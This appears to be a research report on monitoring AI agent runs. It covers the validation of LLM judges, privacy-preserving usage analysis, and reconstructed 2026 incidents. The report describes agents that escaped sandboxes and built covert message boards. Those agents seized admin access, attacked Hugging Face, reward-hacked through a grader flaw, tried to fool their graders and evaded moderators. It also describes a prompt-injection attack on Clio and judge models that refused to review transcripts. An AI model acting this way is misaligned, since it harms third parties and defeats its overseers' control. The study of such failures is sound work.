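The chosen judge and a second judge disagreed on only 151 of 2,880 responses (5.2%), but in 133 of those cases the chosen judge alone labeled the response a refusal. Its refusal rate was therefore about four percentage points higher. If most disagreements are in the same direction, averaging over more transcripts won't remove the difference.

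Borderline cases show whether the judge and human reviewers apply the same definition. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* deliberately included such cases in its 30-transcript check, introduced in the section on sampling. Two of its judges agreed with the human annotator on every run the annotator could decide. The annotator marked two runs "can't tell", which is better than recording a guess as the correct answer.

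The third judge looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked a question. It disagreed with the annotator on three of ten runs, and its estimated precision was 55%. In all three, the annotator had mistakenly ignored edits that the written definition covered. With those labels corrected, the judge's precision in the check is 100%.

Still, a team that reexamines only the disagreements can only raise the measured agreement, because it won't find cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake. A fairer procedure would also recheck some of the runs on which they agreed. The check also provides little evidence about long runs, because the coding sessions used to build its transcripts had a median of eight turns.

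Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their judges' scores with one person's ratings of 65 transcripts. The person didn't know which judge had given which score, but could see the scores and the judges' reasons, which may have brought the ratings closer to the judges' scores. Every transcript had received a raised score from at least one judge, so the comparison couldn't reveal cases that all the judges had missed. In this limited comparison, newer models did much better than older ones. When each model answered one question at a time, Opus 5 scored 0.82 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the judge ranked the transcripts exactly as the person did and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

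### Why agreement isn't enough

Researchers can also run a judge several times or compare its answers with another model's. Pilditch and colleagues stress that neither method shows the answers are correct, which requires comparing them with something known to be true, usually an expert's verified judgment.

Two leading language models missed a flaw in an early version of Xu's benchmark. This version was supposed to contain examples in which no monitor could identify a leak from one transcript. The models separately reviewed all 40 sets of examples and approved every one. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values without understanding the leak. Fixing the examples overturned three of Xu's findings.

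Automated reviewers are harder to validate on long transcripts because people can't easily supply the correct labels, especially when a single run takes weeks to read. Researchers can plant misbehavior in long harmless transcripts, as Martin and Roger did, so that they know the answers without reading everything. But planted acts may be easier to recognize than natural ones. When Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted one-line attacks, it became much better at finding similar insertions but showed no statistically significant improvement on the firewall test. A monitor could therefore do well on planted attacks and still miss much of the misbehavior that agents produce on their own.

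### When a judge refuses to read

A judge model sometimes refuses to evaluate a transcript, often because the content resembles something its developer trained it to avoid. In one of the comparisons by Ahlqvist and colleagues, refusals by Opus 5 removed 5 to 8 of the 50 test scenarios (10% to 16%), depending on what it had to score.

The main results average the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or use one model's score if the other refused. If a judge refused a scenario under one testing method, the results exclude its scores for that scenario under every method. This keeps the comparison between methods fair, but it limits the results to transcripts that the judges did not refuse.

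A monitoring team can't ignore the runs a judge refuses to read, because they may be among the most important. Ahlqvist and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.8, which they used to criticize the realism of test scenarios, refused more often when the stakes in a scenario were high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, and a judge refuses to read 100 runs, including 20 of the bad ones. If it catches 80% of the other 30 bad runs, it finds 24. A team that leaves out the refused runs might report a recall of 80%, although the judge found only 48% of all the bad runs.

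Sending the refused runs to another model or to people would close some of this gap but would require more review. Reading each run in segments could also help, since a refusal might then leave only one segment unread instead of the whole run.

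## What does privacy-preserving usage analysis show, and what does it hide?

The monitors described so far mostly read runs by a developer's own agents, and they can send any run to a person. Customers' runs are harder to review because they can contain medical questions, business plans and other people's details. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that about 10% of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude contained information that could identify a person or a specific group. They also note that reading conversations all day is repetitive and may expose reviewers to distressing material, and that users send millions of messages daily. Anthropic lets only a few employees open conversations, for limited purposes such as enforcing its rules.

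In aggregate analysis, language models read the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. These descriptions show what people use agents for and how much freedom they give them, but by design they leave out individual runs.

### How Clio works

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It has six steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** A small model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what task the user requested. Its instructions forbid names and other identifying details. Ordinary software records facts such as the number of turns.
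2. **Group similar conversations.** Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then finds a set of central points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describe the rest.** A larger model reads 50 summaries from inside a group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description without private details.
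5. **Check for leaks.** A model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.
6. **Build a hierarchy.** A model arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, which analysts can explore on a map or as a tree.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At the same prices, 100,000 agent runs of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $1,270.

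To test Clio's accuracy, its developers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it scored 84%. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was in summaries of long conversations with several topics, which left out some of the user's requests. Summaries of long agent runs may have the same fault.

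In a privacy test, a model rated the text from 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The last result is weaker than it looks because there are far fewer groups than conversations. If groups averaged 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate, the model checked only about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of descriptions could still contain private information.

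### The misuse Clio helped find

Clio can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also led staff to accounts that used one elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play, and to others that resold access to Claude.

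Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the models that flag conversations for breaking its rules. The classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations for ordinary research. For safety work, however, Anthropic turned off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff could link results to accounts and read flagged conversations. These cases therefore don't show that the fully private version would have found the same abuse, although a large network of accounts might have met the minimum group sizes anyway.

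### What aggregate studies say about agents

Anthropic applied the method to agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), using data from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, and from its coding agent, Claude Code.

| | Public API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One tool call, with the text that led up to it | Turns and whole sessions |
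| Sample | 998,481 tool calls | 500,000 turns or sessions in several analyses |
| Strength | Covers thousands of customers | Shows work from start to finish |
| Weakness | Can't link calls into runs | Covers mostly software work |

The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

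Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more often. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

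On the API, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. It judged only 0.8% of calls to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample.

One high-risk group contained attempts to install code that was disguised as ordinary features but would steal access keys. Anthropic believes many of these attempts were security tests, but its researchers could not check because privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data.

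Later studies covered more Claude Code usage. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. METR used Anthropic Insights on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 to estimate how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

### What a few attributes leave out

Clio's cost estimate assumes a 100-token summary, a tenth of the length of an average conversation. A summary of that size would be 130,000 times shorter than the 13-million-token research run in the first section. If Clio summarizes runs by the task the user requested, the invented run in the first section becomes "fix a sales tax function" and is grouped with many other repairs, and the summary omits the edit to the test.

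Analysts could ask whether the agent misbehaved and group conversations by the answers, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using those groups to measure how common harms are. If a question offers no way to answer "nothing notable", Claude will find a fault in nearly every conversation. The instructions for naming groups also slightly favor harmful-sounding titles, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". The accuracy figures in the 2024 paper cover only questions about topics, so they don't apply to judgments of how a model behaved. To measure rates, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

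Studying tool calls separately also hides the connections between them. If an agent copies a password in one call and uploads it in another, researchers see two unconnected actions, probably in different groups. Averages can hide dangerous calls too. Anthropic scored each call's risk from 1 to 10 and reported the mean for each group. If five calls in a group of 1,000 scored 10 and the rest scored 1, the mean would be 1.045.

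The sample also gives more weight to long runs. The main agent in the research run made 554 tool calls, so a random sample of calls would on average include 554 times as many from it as from an agent that made one.

### Why rare behavior stays hidden

Suppose a group must contain at least 50 accounts before analysts can see it, and agents working for 10 accounts begin to disable security alerts. No visible group can form around this behavior alone. K-means would probably put the 10 cases into a larger group nearby, such as one about configuring security software. If that group holds 1,000 conversations, the 50 summaries used to describe it have only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. Even if they do, the description would mostly reflect the other conversations.

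A separate safety classifier, or a monitor that reads individual runs, can flag a conversation even if few others resemble it. But someone has to specify what the classifier should detect, and Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems nobody had anticipated.

A larger sample helps if the behavior is widespread but uncommon. The table shows how common a behavior must be for an average sample to contain enough cases to form a group.

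| Conversations in the sample | Minimum of 50 | Minimum of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

These best cases assume that each instance comes from a different account and that all instances land in the same group. No sample is large enough to reveal a behavior that only ever occurs in 10 accounts. Tamkin and colleagues accept this limit and say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse.

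They also keep the exact number of groups secret. An abuser who knew it could estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

### Protection without a guarantee

Clio's privacy depends largely on language models obeying instructions to omit private details, and there is no proven limit on what could leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness on a local copy of Clio. They planted conversations containing hidden instructions among artificial medical chats and real public chats. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the history they extracted was almost never wrong.

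Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice. In an appendix, it argued that an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the research question or the sampling dates, and that enough of these conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass automated checks and human review.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the group descriptions Anthropic planned to publish. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will also hide more of the rare behavior.

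Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because outside researchers now help design studies, and they or their acquaintances could know enough in advance to plant conversations. The objection is fair, since the auditors worked from finished results and did not test planting. Random sampling still protects most people, because if a study draws 1% of conversations, any particular one has a 1% chance of being included.

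### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds even if a model ignores its instructions. It adds random noise so that the published results are almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. Formally, a method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of results E,

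Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If δ is negligible, one conversation can make a result at most 4% more likely when ε is 0.04, but up to 148 times as likely when ε is 5.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google built a Clio-like system with this guarantee (*URANIA*, 2025). Urania adds noise when it chooses the center of each group of conversations and when it counts the group's members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the description sees only the top keywords, so a private detail or planted instruction in a conversation can't reach it.

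The noise removes much of the detail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues measured how many topics from a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's descriptions. Each ε value below is the sum of the noise settings they report, including 1 for group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Their name for the setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
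| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Between the first and last rows, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. From the first row to the second, the number of descriptions fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu, Cohen and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops some kinds of conversation, though they could not determine which.

A model judge preferred the surviving descriptions to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Both kinds still scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge rated them separately.

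Strong privacy protection reduces accuracy less when the dataset is larger. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to analyze 2.1 million conversations in which people generated or edited images with Google's Gemini. It reported on roughly 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, and excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. If all of that ε went to counting group members, the noise would typically change each count by about 25, which is half of a group of 50 but 1% of a group of 2,500.

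Urania's guarantee applies to single conversations, so it is weaker for people who have many. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 grows to 4, which allows their data to make a given result about 55 times more likely. Earlier methods also tend to publish each attribute separately, according to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer differentially private method. An analyst might learn how many agents had administrator access and how many skipped a confirmation, but not how many agents with that access skipped one.

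The privacy guarantee is a limitation for safety work. If an agent breaks into another company's computers during one conversation, the published results must look almost the same as if it hadn't. Suppose a report would mention break-ins 1% of the time by chance. With an ε of 0.04 and a negligible δ, a real break-in could raise that chance to at most 1.04%.

### What outsiders can check

In spring 2026, Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of Claude's users. Each group wrote its own questions and received descriptions and counts based on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic later published this data, so anyone can check whether the researchers' conclusions follow from it.

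Outsiders saw none of the conversations, so they can't check whether the descriptions match them. They also have to trust Anthropic to sample fairly. Anthropic reviewed the groups before sharing them and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them in each study, including some that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why, but they could not inspect the originals.

Badly worded questions can also distort the results. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading groups when Anthropic applied them to Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

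The pilot also left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it can't show how agents behave inside most companies' systems. METR's sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

With differential privacy, outsiders can check the proof, but they still have to trust the company to run the method as described. Checking accuracy requires evidence from outside the system. METR had such evidence because an earlier study had recorded how long developers took on particular tasks, and Claude's estimates correlated with those times. Researchers who want to know how often customers' agents misbehave have no comparable record.

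## How long has misbehavior in agent runs gone unnoticed?

OpenAI took 69 days to recognize what its agents were doing in the attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented incident of 2026. People at OpenAI had seen signs of the misbehavior 55 days before the company recognized it, so unread transcripts explain only part of the delay.

### Four dates for each incident

An incident has four dates that are easy to confuse. The first misbehavior is the earliest known act that the agent was not allowed to take. The first signal is when a person notices or a tool flags something odd. Recognition is when people with the authority to respond understand what the agents are doing, and disclosure is when the public learns of it. The discovery delay is the time from the first misbehavior to recognition. A blank cell in the table means the date is unknown.

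| Incident (2026) | First misbehavior | First signal | Recognition | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations during tests | April | | | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini test | May | | | September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | May 12 | About May 26 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | May 24 | By June 2 (a wiki moderator) | Perhaps June 21 | September 4 |
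| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | | August | Government told September 10, public by September 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute test runs | July 25–28 | | | By August 5 |
| OpenAI training run reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within minutes | Within about two hours (alleged) | By September 25 |
| Gemini agents probe Epoch AI's website | October 20 | | | By November 16 |

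These dates vary in quality. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives many events to the minute. Anthropic traced its cases to misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Australian dates are provisional because a forensic investigation was still under way when YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) appeared at the end of September. The months for Google's test are also provisional. In the October case, Epoch AI, a research organization, could not independently confirm which models had visited its site, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

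Only four of the eight rows have a recognition date, and one of those dates is inferred and another is alleged. The disclosure date is a poor substitute because the delay between recognition and disclosure varies. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face case, but if it understood the wiki case on June 21, the public didn't learn of that one for another 75 days. Anthropic made its announcement three to four months after its first breach, and the table doesn't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed.

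Apart from the September case, the shortest gap between misbehavior and disclosure was at the UK AI Security Institute. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), which appears to cover the same runs, was published on August 5, eight days after they ended. Because the institute's team tests agents professionally and had so few runs to review, it was much better placed to notice misbehavior quickly than a company with millions of runs.

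### What happened at OpenAI

The misbehavior began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents, but the run had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages, one of the few tools it had. It failed, but it left a file in the store. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents to upload the file. Agents that came across such notes added their own, and came to use the store as a message board.

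By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The alert of June 27, described in the section on monitor models, led responders to the message board, but the evaluation continued. Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the store. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an administrator-level break-in, including an unauthorized user account. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed, or did not see why it mattered that agents were talking to each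 other. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 and had a new board by that afternoon. From July 11 to July 13 they attacked Hugging Face, running commands on 41 production servers and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

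On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the store. Responders began stopping the hacking evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and both companies realized they were probably investigating the same event.

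The delay up to July 20 was 9 days counting from the break-in on July 11, or 69 days counting from the first note on May 12. OpenAI has also found a file that agents wrote to the store on April 20, which would make the delay 91 days, though nothing suggests that this file did any harm. Before OpenAI published the May events, The Decoder could say only that the delay was "at least a week".

### Unread transcripts and misread signals

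The next table divides the 69 days by what people at OpenAI are known to have noticed.

| Period | Days | What people had noticed | Why the delay continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 to May 26 | 14 | Nothing | The evidence sat in unread records |
| May 26 to June 27 | 32 | One team had seen the board and the internet access | The observation did not lead to a response |
| June 27 to July 5 | 8 | On-call staff had traced an alert to the board | They let the evaluation continue |
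| July 5 to July 8 | 3 | Responders had found the break-in at the store | Leaders missed the role of the board |
| July 8 to July 19 | 11 | Nothing new inside the company | No monitor model was reading these runs |
| July 19 to July 20 | 1 | An alert about the store's accounts | Responders were investigating |

By this count, OpenAI had a signal for 43 of the 69 days (62%) but misread it or did not act on it. For another 25 days (36%), nobody had noticed the latest activity, and the evidence was in records that neither people nor monitors were reading.

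The two causes are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A responder who had read the agents' reasoning on June 27 would have had a better chance of understanding the alert. If leaders had understood the board on July 5, they could have kept the evaluation switched off, which might have prevented the 11 unmonitored days in July.

Staff understandably misread the June alert. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a tool that detects such activity will also go off during proper runs. In this case, though, agents on separate tasks were working together, and no alert was designed for that. OpenAI says that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It now plans to name in advance which teams must respond and who may stop a run.

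OpenAI's two accounts, both from August 26, differ slightly on these failures. OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "should have". Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

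### What OpenAI found in its old transcripts

After the incident, OpenAI used monitor models to review the reasoning, actions and final answers in past runs from the training of the internal research model that did most of the damage. It found that the behaviors behind the attack had grown during training. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

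Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It accessed the original through a flaw in the test software, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Nobody caught this at the time, so the reward made similar tricks more likely in later runs. An undetected case does more harm in training than in ordinary use because the model learns from it.

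The agents hid little of this in their reasoning. During the attack, one called its actions against Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. Some agents tried to fool the software that graded them by erasing or altering their own output. OpenAI says that these agents were open about the attempts in their chain of thought, and that no attempt it saw to manipulate the record of their actions changed the logs that graders and monitors read. METR and Redwood Research, whose separate investigation the next section covers, also worked from these records.

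The measured rates are uncertain because OpenAI used hindsight to tune its monitors for this review. The trends are more reliable, because an error that affects early and late runs equally would not change their direction. They would mislead only if the monitors got better or worse at detecting the behavior as the model changed, for example because later agents described their plans more openly.

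### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI had monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs before July, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. It claims that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

Agents first extracted private information from a Hugging Face server early on July 11, so the page would have reached staff by early July 10. If "initial relevant activity" means the return to the internet on July 8, the page could have come up to three days before the breach. Either timing would probably have been early enough to prevent the attack if staff had stopped the evaluation. But discovery would still have taken 57 to 59 days, measured from the first note in May.

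OpenAI's claim doesn't establish whether the monitor would have caught the May notes, which came from training runs. OpenAI already monitored many such runs. If the May runs were among them, older monitors processed the beginnings of the message board, but nobody understood what the monitors had found. If they weren't, the newer system might have shortened the delay by weeks, though OpenAI claims much less than that.

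A larger weakness is that OpenAI ran the test with hindsight. Its researchers had studied the attack for a month and had deliberately improved their monitoring methods' recall for the kinds of behavior involved. A good result under those conditions doesn't predict how well the methods would detect the next incident, which may involve a different channel or a different kind of cooperation. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. A fairer test would freeze the monitor and then try it on misbehavior its designers had never seen.

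The claim also doesn't include a false positive rate. A monitor that alerted staff to every suspicious step in a hacking test would also have caught the July activity, but it would have sent so many other alerts that staff might have ignored the one that mattered.

A timely page isn't enough on its own. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the warning OpenAI now promises, and it led responders to the right evaluation and the message board. A page in July would have helped only if the people who received it had made a different decision from those on call in June. OpenAI has changed its rules to make that more likely. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. Now, after the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

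The September 20 incident is a better test because it happened after OpenAI had designed the new system. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in a lawsuit filed on November 16 that OpenAI detected the behavior within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. These allegations are unproven. The incident appears to be the September case from the section on monitor models, in which a person began reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the model reaching the internet. If both accounts are right, the monitor worked quickly, and most of the two hours passed after a person had started reviewing the alert.

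One catch in one attempt is too little evidence to establish how often the monitor succeeds. At 95% confidence, its true recall could be as low as 5%. The attempt is also in the record only because the monitor caught it.

OpenAI made similar retrospective claims for other safeguards. In preliminary experiments, it ran auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on some runs from the incident and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also found that agents given the instructions and software of its public products can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation. The second result comes from new runs, so it depends less on hindsight, but it covers only this one evaluation.

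### Long runs and unsolvable tasks

OpenAI gave agents in the evaluation different amounts of reasoning effort, in some cases far more than customers can buy. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved.

That contrast is even larger than it looks. The unsolved set contained 198 tasks and the rest of the evaluation contained 700. If N tasks came up on the board, then 0.93N of the 198 unsolved tasks did so, and 0.07N of the 700 others. The ratio of the two rates is

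(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Since 0.93N can't be more than 198, N was at most about 212. No more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, or 2%, can have come up at all.

The result for reasoning effort is less clear. If OpenAI ran the same tasks at the same time at every level of effort, effort itself explains the rise, because the tasks were equally hard. But the board also grew from day to day, and agents with more effort ran for longer, so they had more time to come across a board that other agents had already built. In that case, longer runs would be riskier mainly where agents can meet each other, and a long run in a properly sealed environment would be safer than you would expect from these numbers.

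Some agents kept going after they had what they needed. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. They therefore continued to attack Hugging Face in search of a proper solution, in many cases for days. OpenAI's own grader did not make that check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores, and a reviewer who looked only at scores would not have noticed it.

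OpenAI identified the 198 unsolved tasks in its investigation after the attack. In future evaluations, reviewers could compile such a list beforehand from the scores of earlier attempts and use it to decide what to read. The runs on those 198 tasks cover 93% of the tasks discussed on the board and would make up 22% of the text if all runs were equally long. Their actual share of the text is probably larger, because agents that never give up on an impossible task write the longest transcripts.

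### From recognition to disclosure

The wiki case shows how long a company can know about misbehavior before the public does. OpenAI's agents, which had permission to use the internet for web research tasks, began leaving each other messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* dates the first successful post to May 24 and mass coordination to June 16. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says the agents exchanged thousands of messages over a period of weeks, and a moderator had noticed by June 2. On June 19, an agent warned the others that a moderator was deleting pages and directed them to a backup.

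Visits associated with OpenAI followed on June 21, and the posting mostly stopped the next day. The outside researchers who found the messages infer that OpenAI intervened. That is plausible, but the visits alone don't show what the visitors understood, and agents posted again on July 1 and 2.

The public learned of the case on September 4, when the researchers published their findings, 103 days after the first post. OpenAI acknowledged it a day later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said the company refused to answer, Fortune (2026)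 reports.

In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explains that it regarded the wiki case as similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behavior. European Union law also leaves a gap. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that these duties begin when a model goes on the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never did. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents chatting on a dormant wiki don't clearly fall into either category.

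### The cases nobody has found

Any table of discovery delays leaves out misbehavior that nobody has discovered, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate, and people discover half of them after 10 days and the other half after 300 days. If a researcher collects every known incident that occurred in the past 150 days, all of them will have a delay of 10 days, although the true average is 155 days.

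Statisticians call this right truncation. They can partly correct for it by giving more weight to slow discoveries, which had less chance of entering the data, but the correction works only for delays shorter than the period studied. Agents rarely caused incidents of this size before 2026, so no record can yet include a case that takes two years to discover. Cases that nobody ever discovers will also be missing from later records.

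The wiki investigation shows how quickly people can find more cases once they start looking. Within a week of the first report, the researchers had added 10 more websites where agents had left messages, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were small, and many lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could usually read the messages but could not tell which company ran the agents. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new sites suggested agents had been active both before and after the period covered by the original report.

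Delays for known cases also tend to grow as investigators learn more, because they can find earlier misbehavior while the date it was noticed stays the same. The Hugging Face delay grew from at least a week to 69 days for this reason. OpenAI calls the April 20 file the "first known instance" of its kind, which leaves open the possibility of earlier ones.

Many recognized cases are missing from the public record too. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported 27 incidents. IBTimes UK stresses that the larger number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The table at the start of this section lists four incidents from OpenAI. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and argued that all large developers face similar risks. If so, the table's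 rows for other companies are incomplete as well.

The known cases are probably not typical. In at least three rows of the table, outsiders (Hugging Face, the wiki moderator and Epoch AI) noticed the agents' activity on their own systems. No outsider would see an agent switch off a check inside the company that runs it. Successful concealment also keeps cases out of the record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combined overreach with some form of deception. The deception eventually failed in all 25, or METR could not have listed them.

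A company could measure its own delay in noticing misbehavior without this bias by planting harmless misbehavior in live runs and not telling the reviewers. It would know exactly when each test began, and it could count a test that nobody noticed as a miss instead of leaving it out of the data.

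## What happened when AI agents read the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident?

The three outside investigators who examined the attack on Hugging Face could not read the whole record in their six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents covered material that would have taken people decades to read, but they also made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time.

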